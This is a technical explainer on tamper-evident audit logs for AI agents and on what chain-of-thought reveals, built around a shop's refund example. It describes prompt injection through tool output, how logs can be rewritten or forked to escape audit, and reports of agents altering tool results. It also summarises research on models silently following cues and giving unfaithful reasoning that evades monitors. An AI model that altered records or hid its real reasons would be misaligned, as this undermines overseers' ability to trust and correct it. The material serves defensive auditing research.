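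The record should contain the arguments the harness executed. If the harness supplied the order number itself, or changed anything the model wrote, it should also store what the model wrote. The policy field includes the rule's version because the limit may have been 50 dollars a week earlier.

The approver is null because the shop's policy allows a refund of 40 dollars without approval. An explicit null is better than a missing field, which could also mean that an employee approved the refund and the harness failed to log it. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run, such as retries, and suggest that systems may need to mark where each phase begins and ends.

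The last field is a fingerprint of the request the harness sent to the provider. A reviewer who has a saved copy of that request can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one. Reviewers can't reconstruct a lost request from its fingerprint, so the harness has to save the text as well. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the system message that the provider adds later.

Harness code should write this entry because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness should write a first version before it runs the tool. Otherwise, a crash during the refund could leave the harness with no entry for a payment that the payment service had completed.

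### How identifiers join the records

Suppose the shop's accountant questions refund R-5518. An investigator can follow the identifiers from one system to the next:

1. The payment log gives the order number, the amount and the refund number.
2. The harness entry with the same refund number gives the call and run identifiers.
3. The run identifier leads to the transcript, which contains Ana's instruction and the look-up result.
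4. The response identifier lets the shop ask the provider about that particular model call.

Without the refund number in the tool's output, the investigator would have to match the two logs by order number, amount and time. That works for a single refund, but it can fail if the agent made two refunds of 20 dollars on the same order within a minute.

Some gaps obscure who was responsible more than when events happened. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses third-party software to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's instruction, so the second agent appears to have acted alone.

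A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can test, such as "refunds above 100 dollars need a person's approval". They write π(L) for the result of checking a rule π against a record L, which can be comply, violate or ⊥ (undecidable). If π requires a field that is missing from every entry that could help decide it, then π(L) = ⊥. For example, if a log has no approver field, an auditor can't tell from it whether a 400-dollar refund followed the rule, however many entries it contains.

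In the study of existing agent logs that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the rule-checking program caught most attack sequences but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. The study also found that planting a single line in a tool's output made a simple check on where data came from miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to a call that the harness had issued closed this loophole. The harness should therefore assign the identifiers itself and not trust any that appear in a tool's text.

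Companies may refuse to share their raw logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few non-sensitive fields. The payment company could then confirm that R-5518 exists and matches the shop's entry without sharing the rest of its log.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Monitoring tools can combine records from different programs more easily if all of them use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has been developing such names for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation. Spans can contain other spans, and together they form a trace. The refund would produce roughly this trace:

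```text
invoke_agent refund-agent-07
    chat model-x
    execute_tool look_up_order
    chat model-x
    execute_tool issue_refund
    chat model-x
```

The three "chat" spans are model calls, and the two "execute_tool" spans are tool executions. If the refund tool runs on an MCP server, the harness can send the trace's identifier with the request so that the server's spans join the same trace. According to Wang, this works only if software on both sides implements the conventions.

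OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call identifier. The arguments and the result are optional fields that users have to turn on, because they may contain sensitive information. Instructions, messages and model outputs are also off by default. With these settings, the entries for a 40-dollar refund and a 400-dollar refund would differ only in identifiers and timing, so an auditor couldn't tell from them how much money the tool paid.

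For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. This lets a company show engineers the timings without showing them customers' messages. The project has not yet documented a common format for these references, so one company's tools may not be able to follow another company's references.

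OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative AI part. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the new name misses older entries. OpenTelemetry also told makers of existing tools not to switch to newer versions by default. Two programs in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and an investigator needs to know which version each one followed.

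According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project moved these definitions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang had found no official release there as of 21 August, and Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* reports that every generative AI convention still has "Development" status. Companies use the conventions anyway. The monitoring company Honeycomb says Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry data and fills in the conversation identifier, the requested model and the tool name.

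### Two proposals for fuller records

Ojewale and colleagues, like Shah and Kathrotia, propose records that go beyond a list of tool calls. The record Ojewale and colleagues propose covers the history of the model and its deployment, from training data through testing to incidents after release. Software reports events to it, such as a completed deployment or a changed configuration. People add approvals, waivers and formal statements, each with an owner, a reason and the systems it applies to.

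For the refund, such a trail could show who raised the limit to 100 dollars and which standing instructions were in use at noon on 7 October. A company could also require an approval entry before any deployment. Ojewale and colleagues demonstrate the design in a small Python library but don't measure whether it helps investigators.

Nian and colleagues object that this framework tracks a model's life cycle rather than an agent's run. It has event types for the start of training and the end of a deployment, but none for tool calls, retries or handovers to sub-agents. Developers could record tool calls in the free-form "details" field, but each company might describe them differently.

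Shah and Kathrotia focus on the run itself. They define a record for each of eight points at which the harness moves information, which they call state transfers:

- A tool result enters the context.
- The harness assembles a prompt from rules, tool definitions and memories.
- Compaction shortens the context.
- The agent writes to memory.
- The harness merges old memories.
- The agent acts on an outside system.
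- The harness restores an earlier state after a failure.
- The agent delegates work to a sub-agent.

Each record includes the time, the responsible person and the checks that ran. It also labels each piece of text with its source and how far to trust it, and links outputs to the inputs they came from. For the refund, the look-up result might be labeled "contains text from the customer", and the refund entry would link to it. A reviewer could then find an injected instruction in the delivery note more quickly. The link proves that the note was in the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the note caused the refund.

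Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included a hidden instruction with a forged source, a rule dropped in compaction, and an approval reused after the harness had restored an earlier state.

| Records kept | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
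| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours the new design because the researchers planted faults in the same transfers their records cover. They also acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the design broadly on live models in production. The table therefore doesn't predict how many real failures a shop would catch.

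The results are more useful for showing which fields matter. The share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3 percent to 48.3 percent without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0 percent without the fields for authorisation and saved server state, and to 83.3 percent without the fields for changes made by compaction and similar rewriting.

The records are small, averaging 524 bytes. If the harness wrote one record each for the assembled prompt, the action and the result in all 50 cycles of the 25-refund job, the total would be about 82 kilobytes. Saving all 50 prompts in full would take more than 10 megabytes, assuming about four bytes per token. Since each prompt mostly repeats the one before, the harness can save only the new part each time and rebuild the full prompt when someone needs it.

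### Actions and details that go missing

If the agent runs a script, refund_batch.py, that refunds 25 orders, the harness logs one command and the payment service logs 25 refunds. To link the command to the refunds, the shop could save a copy of the script and have the script attach the run identifier to each refund. This works only if the script attaches the identifier, and Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged channels among the problems their design leaves open.

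A sub-agent has its own run, so its entries need the identifier of the run that started it. The "parent_run_id" field in the refund entry is for this identifier. The harness should also record the exact task it passed to the sub-agent, so a reviewer can tell whether the main agent left out the customer's condition or the sub-agent ignored it.

When a record doesn't name the agents, a reviewer can sometimes still work out which one wrote a passage. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a faint statistical signal to each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. In a test without any agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 22 to 24 percent, compared with at most about 4 percent for the other methods tested. The signal only identifies which agent wrote a text,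 so a log of tool calls is still needed to show which one took an action, such as issuing a refund.

Before compaction, the harness can save the full transcript and record its location. Afterwards, it can compare the old context with the new one. A simple program can detect that an order number has disappeared, but checking whether a reworded rule still means the same thing requires a model. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the version without model checks missed more faults than the version with them, and all the additional faults it missed were reworded rules. Neither check works on the content of OpenAI's encrypted compaction items.

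Redaction, which removes sensitive details from a log, can also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. If the harness replaces all arguments with "[redacted]", nobody can check a refund against the 100-dollar limit. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing some identifiers as keyed hashes, which only someone with a secret key can compute. A reviewer could then tell that two refunds went to the same order without learning its number. With an ordinary hash, anyone could find the number by trying every possible order number until one matched.

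A keyed hash can show whether two values are equal, but not which is larger. The shop should therefore keep the refund amount readable, and either hide the customer's name or move it to restricted storage.

### Replaying a log and re-running the model

To replay a log, an investigator goes through the recorded model outputs and tool results in order, without calling the model or the payment service, so the agent's choices stay the same every time. For example, the shop could replay last month's refunds under a new limit of 30 dollars and find that the harness would have stopped the refund on order 1042. The shop couldn't find out what the agent would have done next, because the log contains no model output that follows such a refusal.

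Ojewale and colleagues also use "replay" for a different check, which tests for altered log entries by recomputing the fingerprints that link them.

Re-running a saved prompt through the model may produce a different response, because software picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Many services accept a seed, a number that controls this random choice, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". The provider may also have changed its system message or retired the model version that produced the original response.

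Suppose the shop re-runs the prompt 20 times and the model requests the 40-dollar refund in 17 of those runs. This suggests that the model often responds to that prompt by requesting a refund, but neither the 17 matching outputs nor the other three show whether the log of the original tool call is accurate. During these tests, the harness has to return the recorded results instead of running the tools, or the customer could receive 17 more refunds.

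## How a record is protected against alteration and omission

The harness's entry for refund R-5518 shows order 1042, the amount of $40 and the rule that allowed the payment. Before relying on it, an auditor needs to know whether anyone changed the entry, whether other entries are missing, who wrote it, and whether it was true at the time. Cryptography can expose changes and many deletions, and it can tie an entry to the holder of a key, but it can't show that the harness recorded what happened.

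### Detecting a changed record

A hash chain links each record to all the records before it. It relies on the short fingerprints that a hash function computes. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. For each new record rᵢ, the harness joins the record to the previous fingerprint and hashes the two together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

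The first calculation uses an agreed starting value, h₀. The table shows a log of three refunds, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

| Record | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint if the first amount becomes 400 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁: order 1042, 40 dollars | h₁ = 3f9a | c07e |
| r₂: order 1043, 25 dollars | h₂ = 81d2 | 5b16 |
| r₃: order 1051, 60 dollars | h₃ = e64c | 29f8 |

If someone changes 40 to 400 in the stored log but doesn't change the fingerprints, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets c07e for the first record instead of the logged 3f9a. The other two fingerprints also fail to match, although those records are unchanged, because each calculation includes the previous result. If someone had changed only the second record, h₁ would still match, so the first mismatch shows where the changes begin.

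The auditor has to hash the same text that the harness hashed. "40" and "40.00" are the same amount but have different fingerprints, so the log format has to prescribe one way of writing each value.

### Detecting a missing record

An administrator who controls the whole log can remove a record without breaking the chain. To hide the refund on order 1043, the administrator deletes r₂, joins r₃ to h₁ and computes a new fingerprint. The log now has two records, and both fingerprints match. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the administrator can renumber them. *aiAuthZ*, which both numbers and chains its entries, states that a rewrite of the whole table can be detected only by comparing it with a fingerprint stored elsewhere.

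Such a rewrite is quick. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a measured time of about 48 microseconds per record for its recording software. At that speed, an administrator could rebuild a log of 17,600 records in less than a second.

A witness, a party outside the operator's control, can expose the deletion by keeping the record count and the latest fingerprint. After the third refund, the harness sends the witness a checkpoint containing the count, 3, and the fingerprint, e64c. The shortened log has only two records. The administrator could add an invented record to restore the count, but the third fingerprint would no longer be e64c. If the log later grows to 5,000 records, the auditor can use the count to find the third record, whose fingerprint must still be e64c. The witness doesn't need order numbers or customer names.

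The administrator can still rewrite anything recorded since the last checkpoint. If the harness writes one record per second, sending a checkpoint every 100 records leaves up to 100 seconds of records exposed, and sending one every 1,000 records leaves up to about 17 minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator could also delay checkpoints on purpose, so someone has to check that they arrive on time.

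A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, each with a valid chain, and show one to the auditor and the other to the customer. This is called a split view. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, counters it with a method developed by Syta and colleagues, in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. To present a split view, the operator would then need the witnesses to sign conflicting checkpoints.

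### Proving one record without showing the rest

To check a chain against a checkpoint, the auditor needs every record up to that point. If a customer disputes one refund among 17,600 records, the shop may not want to hand over the other 17,599. A Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, lets the shop prove that the one record is in the log. For four records, it works as follows:

1. The harness hashes each record, which gives the fingerprints a, b, c and d.
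2. It hashes them in pairs, which gives p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d).
3. It hashes the pair p and q to get a single fingerprint, the root, and sends the root to the witness.

To prove that the first record is in the log, the shop gives the auditor that record, b and q. The auditor computes a from the record, p from a and b, and the root from p and q, then compares this root with the witness's copy. The other three records stay private.

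A log of four records needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 17,600 records needs at most 15, because 17,600 is between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768). At 32 bytes each, 15 hashes take up 480 bytes, while the full log would take up about 9 megabytes at 512 bytes per record.

These methods are much older than AI agents. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposed a tree structure for logs so that nobody has to trust the log's keeper. Auditors ask the keeper to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. In the paper's tests, the design handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, also uses Merkle proofs. These proofs deter tampering only if somebody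 requests them.

### Actions that never reach the log

A witness can't detect that a record is missing if the record was never logged. If the harness doesn't log the refund on order 1043, for example, the chain and every checkpoint will still be valid.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for investigating agents that is meant to make some of these omissions visible. It places recorders at model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries separately for each channel. If the tool-call channel has entries 16 and 18 but no 17, an auditor knows that an entry is missing.

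Numbering can reveal a missing record only on channels that have a recorder, so a refund that a script sends outside them leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit in their own design. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. An auditor could then check that the operator hadn't disabled recording. They haven't built this, and it wouldn't cover actions that reach the payment system by another route.

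### Who wrote the record

The harness adds a digital signature to each record using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can edit the stored log can recompute the hash chain, but can't sign the altered records without the private key.

Signatures don't protect against whoever holds the private key. If the shop's administrator has it, they can delete a refund, rebuild the chain and sign every record again, so the auditor still needs a checkpoint from a witness. A valid signature also identifies only the key, not who used it. If the agent's shell can use the harness's private key, an injected instruction could lead the agent to sign a false record.

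Bindschaedler and colleagues base their assumptions about intruders on 1999 work by Schneier and Kelsey. A logging system can't guarantee the truth of anything written after an intruder takes over the machine, but it can protect earlier entries, a property called forward integrity. The system can do this by deriving a new secret key from the old one after each entry and then erasing the old one. An intruder who steals the current key can forge new entries but can't work out the keys that protect earlier ones.

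Nian and colleagues rank the protection of agent records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. They say a third party can verify a signed record without relying on the original system, but this overstates the protection if the operator holds the signing key and there is no outside checkpoint. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a continuation of the same work, is clearer because it treats completeness as a separate condition from integrity.

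The receiving system can also sign. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes this for agents that run on another company's computers. If the shop rented its refund agent from such a company, the process would be:

1. The agent calls the payment service with an access token that contains the shop's public encryption key.
2. The payment service writes a receipt with the type of action, its status, the time, and fingerprints of the request and the response.
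3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, and signs it with the service's own key.
4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log whose checkpoints independent witnesses sign.
5. The shop finds the receipt by using a fingerprint of the token, then decrypts it.

The company that runs the agent can't forge this receipt, because it doesn't have the payment service's key. But the receipt normally contains only a fingerprint of the request, so the shop needs another copy of the request to confirm that the amount was 40 dollars. Figuera also acknowledges that a service could collude with the company and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. An agent that never calls the service also produces no receipt, so the shop can't tell from a missing receipt whether the action took place.

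### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. Sharif submitted it to the IETF and revised it in August. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual draft with no consensus behind it. It isn't an adopted standard, and it competes with other proposals. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft from May, would instead combine the IETF's existing work on attestation and transparency logs.

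In Sharif's format, each record contains a SHA-256 fingerprint of the complete previous record. Signatures are optional. The last record in a session should contain a fingerprint computed from the whole chain and the number of records, which the operator can store with an outside party.

The August revision added a field that shows whether the harness wrote a record before, during or after the action. For a high-risk system that moves money, the format requires one record of the authorisation before the payment and another of the outcome afterwards. A log written only after the payment can't prove that any check came first. The new field doesn't prove it either, because software could falsely write "pre_execution" after making the payment. An outside timestamp on the authorisation would help if it were earlier than the payment time in the payment service's log.

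An operator can also delete an entire session without breaking any other chain, because each session starts a new chain with an empty previous fingerprint. Sharif recommends storing each session's fingerprint in a separate append-only system, which would expose the deletion if the operator can't alter that system.

Privacy rules create another difficulty. The format forbids raw input and output in the records, so the record of the refund call contains a fingerprint of the arguments, and the shop has to keep the readable amount elsewhere. When the law requires a deletion, the shop replaces the record with a marker called a tombstone, which changes the record's fingerprint and breaks the link to the next record. The auditor accepts the break because the tombstone includes the original fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* instead hashes a fingerprint of the content rather than the encrypted content, so the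 operator can erase the content without breaking the chain.

In the draft, Sharif estimates that it takes about 0.1 milliseconds to put a record into standard form, 0.01 to hash it and 1 to 2 to sign it. Getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so Sharif recommends requesting timestamps in batches. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. Sharif says the timings are for "commodity hardware" but doesn't describe the test, so they are only a rough guide.

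### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a recorder. Each record has eight parts: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, and the origins of the context, the code and any delegated authority. By design, the recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. It chains the records, groups them into batches of 100 and computes a Merkle root for each batch. It hashes this root together with the previous batch's published hash and publishes the new hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The records stay off the blockchain.

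The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often each version of the recorder detected the tampering. In a fork, the attacker produces a second version of the log with its own valid chain.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
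| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, because no later record contained its fingerprint. The tampering in these tests left later fingerprints unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them would produce a valid alternative log, much like a fork, and only the version with the blockchain detected forks. The 90 and 100 percent figures for the versions without the blockchain are therefore little evidence of how well they would detect tampering by a dishonest operator.

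According to the paper, the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, but the detailed results show that these totals include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes a plain log already took. The protection itself therefore added about 240 bytes and 27 microseconds, far less than the 8.3 milliseconds AEGIS needed to check a call. About one record in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction.

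Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 records would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These are projections from 100 test transactions at assumed prices. The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and parties who already agree on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping service. A blockchain is useful when two companies in a dispute have no third party they both trust.

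The evidence is limited. Most tests used artificial workloads on one computer, and the real agent runs contained only 38 events. The researchers didn't compare the blockchain with a working alternative. They note that if the operator loses the stored records, the published fingerprint proves only that a log existed.

### What 617 security findings can show

Flaws in an agent's software can expose a log kept on the same machine. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with Agent Audit, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them classed as critical. Of all the findings, 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. If the shop's agent had such a flaw, an injected instruction might lead it to run a command that edits the log.

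The scan didn't examine whether the projects keep good records. Nian and colleagues call the count lower-bound evidence because they reason that software with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. That is a reasonable inference, but the number is hard to interpret. A finding is a piece of code that matches a rule, and an attacker may not be able to exploit it. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The count also depends on how much code a project has and which rules the scanner applies.

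The researchers built the scanner themselves and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. Even if many of the findings are false alarms, an operator shouldn't keep the only copy of a log where the agent's tools can change it.

### Whether the record was true when written

A valid chain preserves a false entry just as well as a true one. Suppose faulty harness code sends the payment service a request to refund 400 dollars but logs the amount as 40. The harness hashes and signs the entry, and a witness stores the checkpoint. Every later check succeeds even though the logged amount is wrong.

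An agent can also make a record false by interfering with what the harness receives. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found altered tool results in roughly 7 percent of the agent transcripts they reviewed, all in small tests (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hashing such a transcript afterwards would only preserve the altered results.

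The recorder should therefore run outside the agent's reach, under an account the agent can't use and with a signing key it can't access. For agents with verified identities, Sharif recommends a separate recording component, such as a gateway, that signs with its own key. Sharif also recommends two copies of the log: one that staff can search, and an append-only one run by someone other than the agent's operator. The two parties should compare the copies every hour or day. The comparison would expose a change to one copy, but both copies would contain the same error if the recorder received false information.

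To find that kind of error, the shop has to compare its log with the payment service's own log, in both directions.

| Harness log | Payment log | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 40 dollars | Refund of 400 dollars | The harness logged different arguments from those it sent, or the systems use different units |
| Refund processed | No refund | The tool result was false, or the payment log is incomplete |
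| No entry | Refund of 40 dollars | The harness failed to log the call, someone deleted the entry, or the refund bypassed the harness |

Zhao gives an invented example of how an outside log can change an auditor's conclusion. A company's policy requires a person to use its authorisation server to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends externally. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one such email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the authorisation server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete for that period, this email disproves the claim that every such email met the policy. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the logs cover every such email and that each one had an approval.

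The comparison also requires records that include the relevant details. An IETF working group's draft on agent authorisation, known as AIMS, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But as Zhao points out, the draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A refund log that met only this minimum could omit the amount.

The outside log must also be independent. If the shop runs its own payment software and one administrator can edit both logs, that person can make them match. The shop's bank statement would then be better evidence of how much money left the account.

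## What the model's written reasoning shows and hides

The shop's bank statement can show whether the agent paid out 40 dollars or 400, but not why the model requested the refund. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer or call a tool, which is text in which they restate the task, try approaches and check results. Before the refund on order 1042, it might read, "Paid, 40 dollars, no earlier refund. Policy allows up to 100. Issue the refund." How far an investigator can treat this text as the reason for the refund depends on which version of it the log holds and how closely it reflects the computation behind the call.

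### Raw text, summaries and encrypted items

The raw chain of thought is the reasoning text exactly as the model produced it. Most operators never receive it. Their logs instead hold a summary written for display, an encrypted item that only the provider can decrypt, or both.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation, states that no setting returns the raw text. An operator can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the default is to return no readable reasoning at all, so the entry before the refund call would look like this:

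```json
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "EpwBCkYICxIM..."
}
```

The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness sends it back unchanged with the tool result, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The server ignores any text the harness adds to the empty "thinking" field. An investigator who finds text in that field therefore has to check whether it came from Anthropic or from the shop's own code.

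Users can easily miss this change. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs on his own computer to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature instead of text. Older logs may contain more, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

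OpenAI's hosted models work similarly. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, the company doesn't expose raw reasoning and includes a summary only if the developer requests one. If OpenAI isn't storing the conversation, the harness can request encrypted reasoning items and pass them back with later calls. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse.

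| Model | What the operator can log | Who can read the raw text |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, default setting | An empty text field and an encrypted copy | Anthropic |
| Recent Claude models, summaries on | A summary and an encrypted copy | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | A token count, plus a summary or encrypted item on request | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss, run by the operator | The raw text | The operator |

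The last row covers OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the reasoning from later prompts once the model has given its final answer. The harness has to save the reasoning separately, because a log of only the current prompt would lose it.

Even professional testers don't always get to read a model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to a version of GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release in September 2026, and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo couldn't read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.

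A summary is weaker evidence than the raw text because a second model chose what to keep. The phrase "checked the returns policy" in a summary may refer to a careful check or a passing mention in the raw text. The number of reasoning tokens gives a rough idea of how much is missing. In one of OpenAI's sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, and a two-sentence summary would omit most of that text.

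Missing reasoning can also mislead a reader. Claude may skip reasoning on a simple request and return no thinking block. If the block is present but empty, the model did reason and the server withheld the text. Forcing a tool call can also produce a response without reasoning, and changing the reasoning setting partway through a turn silently turns reasoning off for that request. The harness should log the setting with each call so a reader can tell these cases apart.

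### Why the text is not a copy of the computation

A model produces each token by performing a long numerical calculation on everything in its context. The chain of thought contains only the resulting tokens, not the intermediate numbers. Later tokens, including the tool call, depend on the written reasoning but also directly on the prompt.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these two routes using P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that decides the answer follows the path P → C → A. A model can also take a shortcut, P → A, and write reasoning that has little to do with the result. Suppose the order record contains the sentence "always refund this customer". The model could write out a check of the returns policy even though that sentence determined the refund. The check would be enough to justify the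 refund, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that the model would have issued it without the check.

Researchers test for the shortcut by changing the written reasoning. One method cuts the reasoning short or removes steps to see whether the model still reaches the same answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts an error and measures whether the model follows it. In the refund example, a tester could change "40 dollars" to "60 dollars" in the reasoning and let the model continue. A call for 60 dollars would show that the text controlled the amount, while a call for 40 would show that the model took the amount from elsewhere in its context.

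*Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which the influence of the written reasoning on the answer varied so much between tasks that faithfulness can't be a fixed property of a model. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. The same paper also cites work that calls some reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

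In an audit, a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what led to a simple action such as a 40-dollar refund, because a current model hardly needs to write anything down to match a 40-dollar request to a 40-dollar order. Reasoning about a dispute over 25 partly returned orders is probably better evidence, because the model would have trouble getting the total right without writing out the intermediate steps.

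### Experiments with planted hints

In 2025, Anthropic researchers measured how often reasoning models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. In this kind of test, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume it used the hint and check whether its chain of thought mentions it. According to the summary in *Mind the GAP* (2026), models mentioned the hint in fewer than 20 percent of the cases where they used it.

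The figure comes from models that are now old, and it doesn't mean that 80 percent of all reasoning is false. Written reasoning is least reliable when a model can answer without it, as these models often could on such questions. *Lie to Me* also cites research that distinguishes performance on hint tests from faithfulness in ordinary use, though that research found unfaithful reasoning in both.

A newer experiment is closer to an agent's situation. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 prompts about matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Almost all the prompts contained a cue about the user's views. The researchers placed the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. In some prompts the cue was a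 plain statement of the preference, and in others it was raw material such as emails or browsing history.

They then counted two things among the answers that took a side. The first was how often the answer matched the user's preference, F. The second was how often the reasoning behind a matching answer stated a decision to tailor it, V. The rate of silent adoption is

F × (1 − V)

If 50 of 100 answers match the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning behind 30 of those 50, V is 60 percent and silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent.

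On all 15 models, the reasoning stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also silently adopted the cue more often when it came from a tool result, by 3 to 21 points. They disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material. An agent gets most of its information from tools, often as raw records, so hint tests that use only the user's message probably make its reasoning look more complete than it is.

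Gema and colleagues added an instruction to name every source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent adoption between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages, which made the reasoning less complete. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A shop therefore can't rely on a standing instruction to get complete reasons.

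The experiment is a limited guide to agents because the researchers wrote the tool call, so no model chose to look anything up, and the output was an opinion rather than an action. A language model judged whether the reasoning stated a decision. A second judge found disclosure more often for every model, but the main findings held. Some answers may also have matched the preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but any remaining coincidences would inflate the figures for silent adoption.

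### Monitorability

A reader of a log often wants to know something narrower than the model's true reasons, such as whether the agent followed an instruction hidden in a delivery note. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect such things from the record. Unfaithful reasoning can still be monitorable. For example, it may give a false reason for a refund but quote the delivery note, which could alert a reader. Faithful reasoning can also be hard to monitor if it gives the true reason in a few cryptic symbols that readers may not understand.

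In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured two parts of monitorability: whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning, and whether that reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The leading models of the time scored well on both. The researchers present their method as a complement to testing monitors against models that try to evade them.

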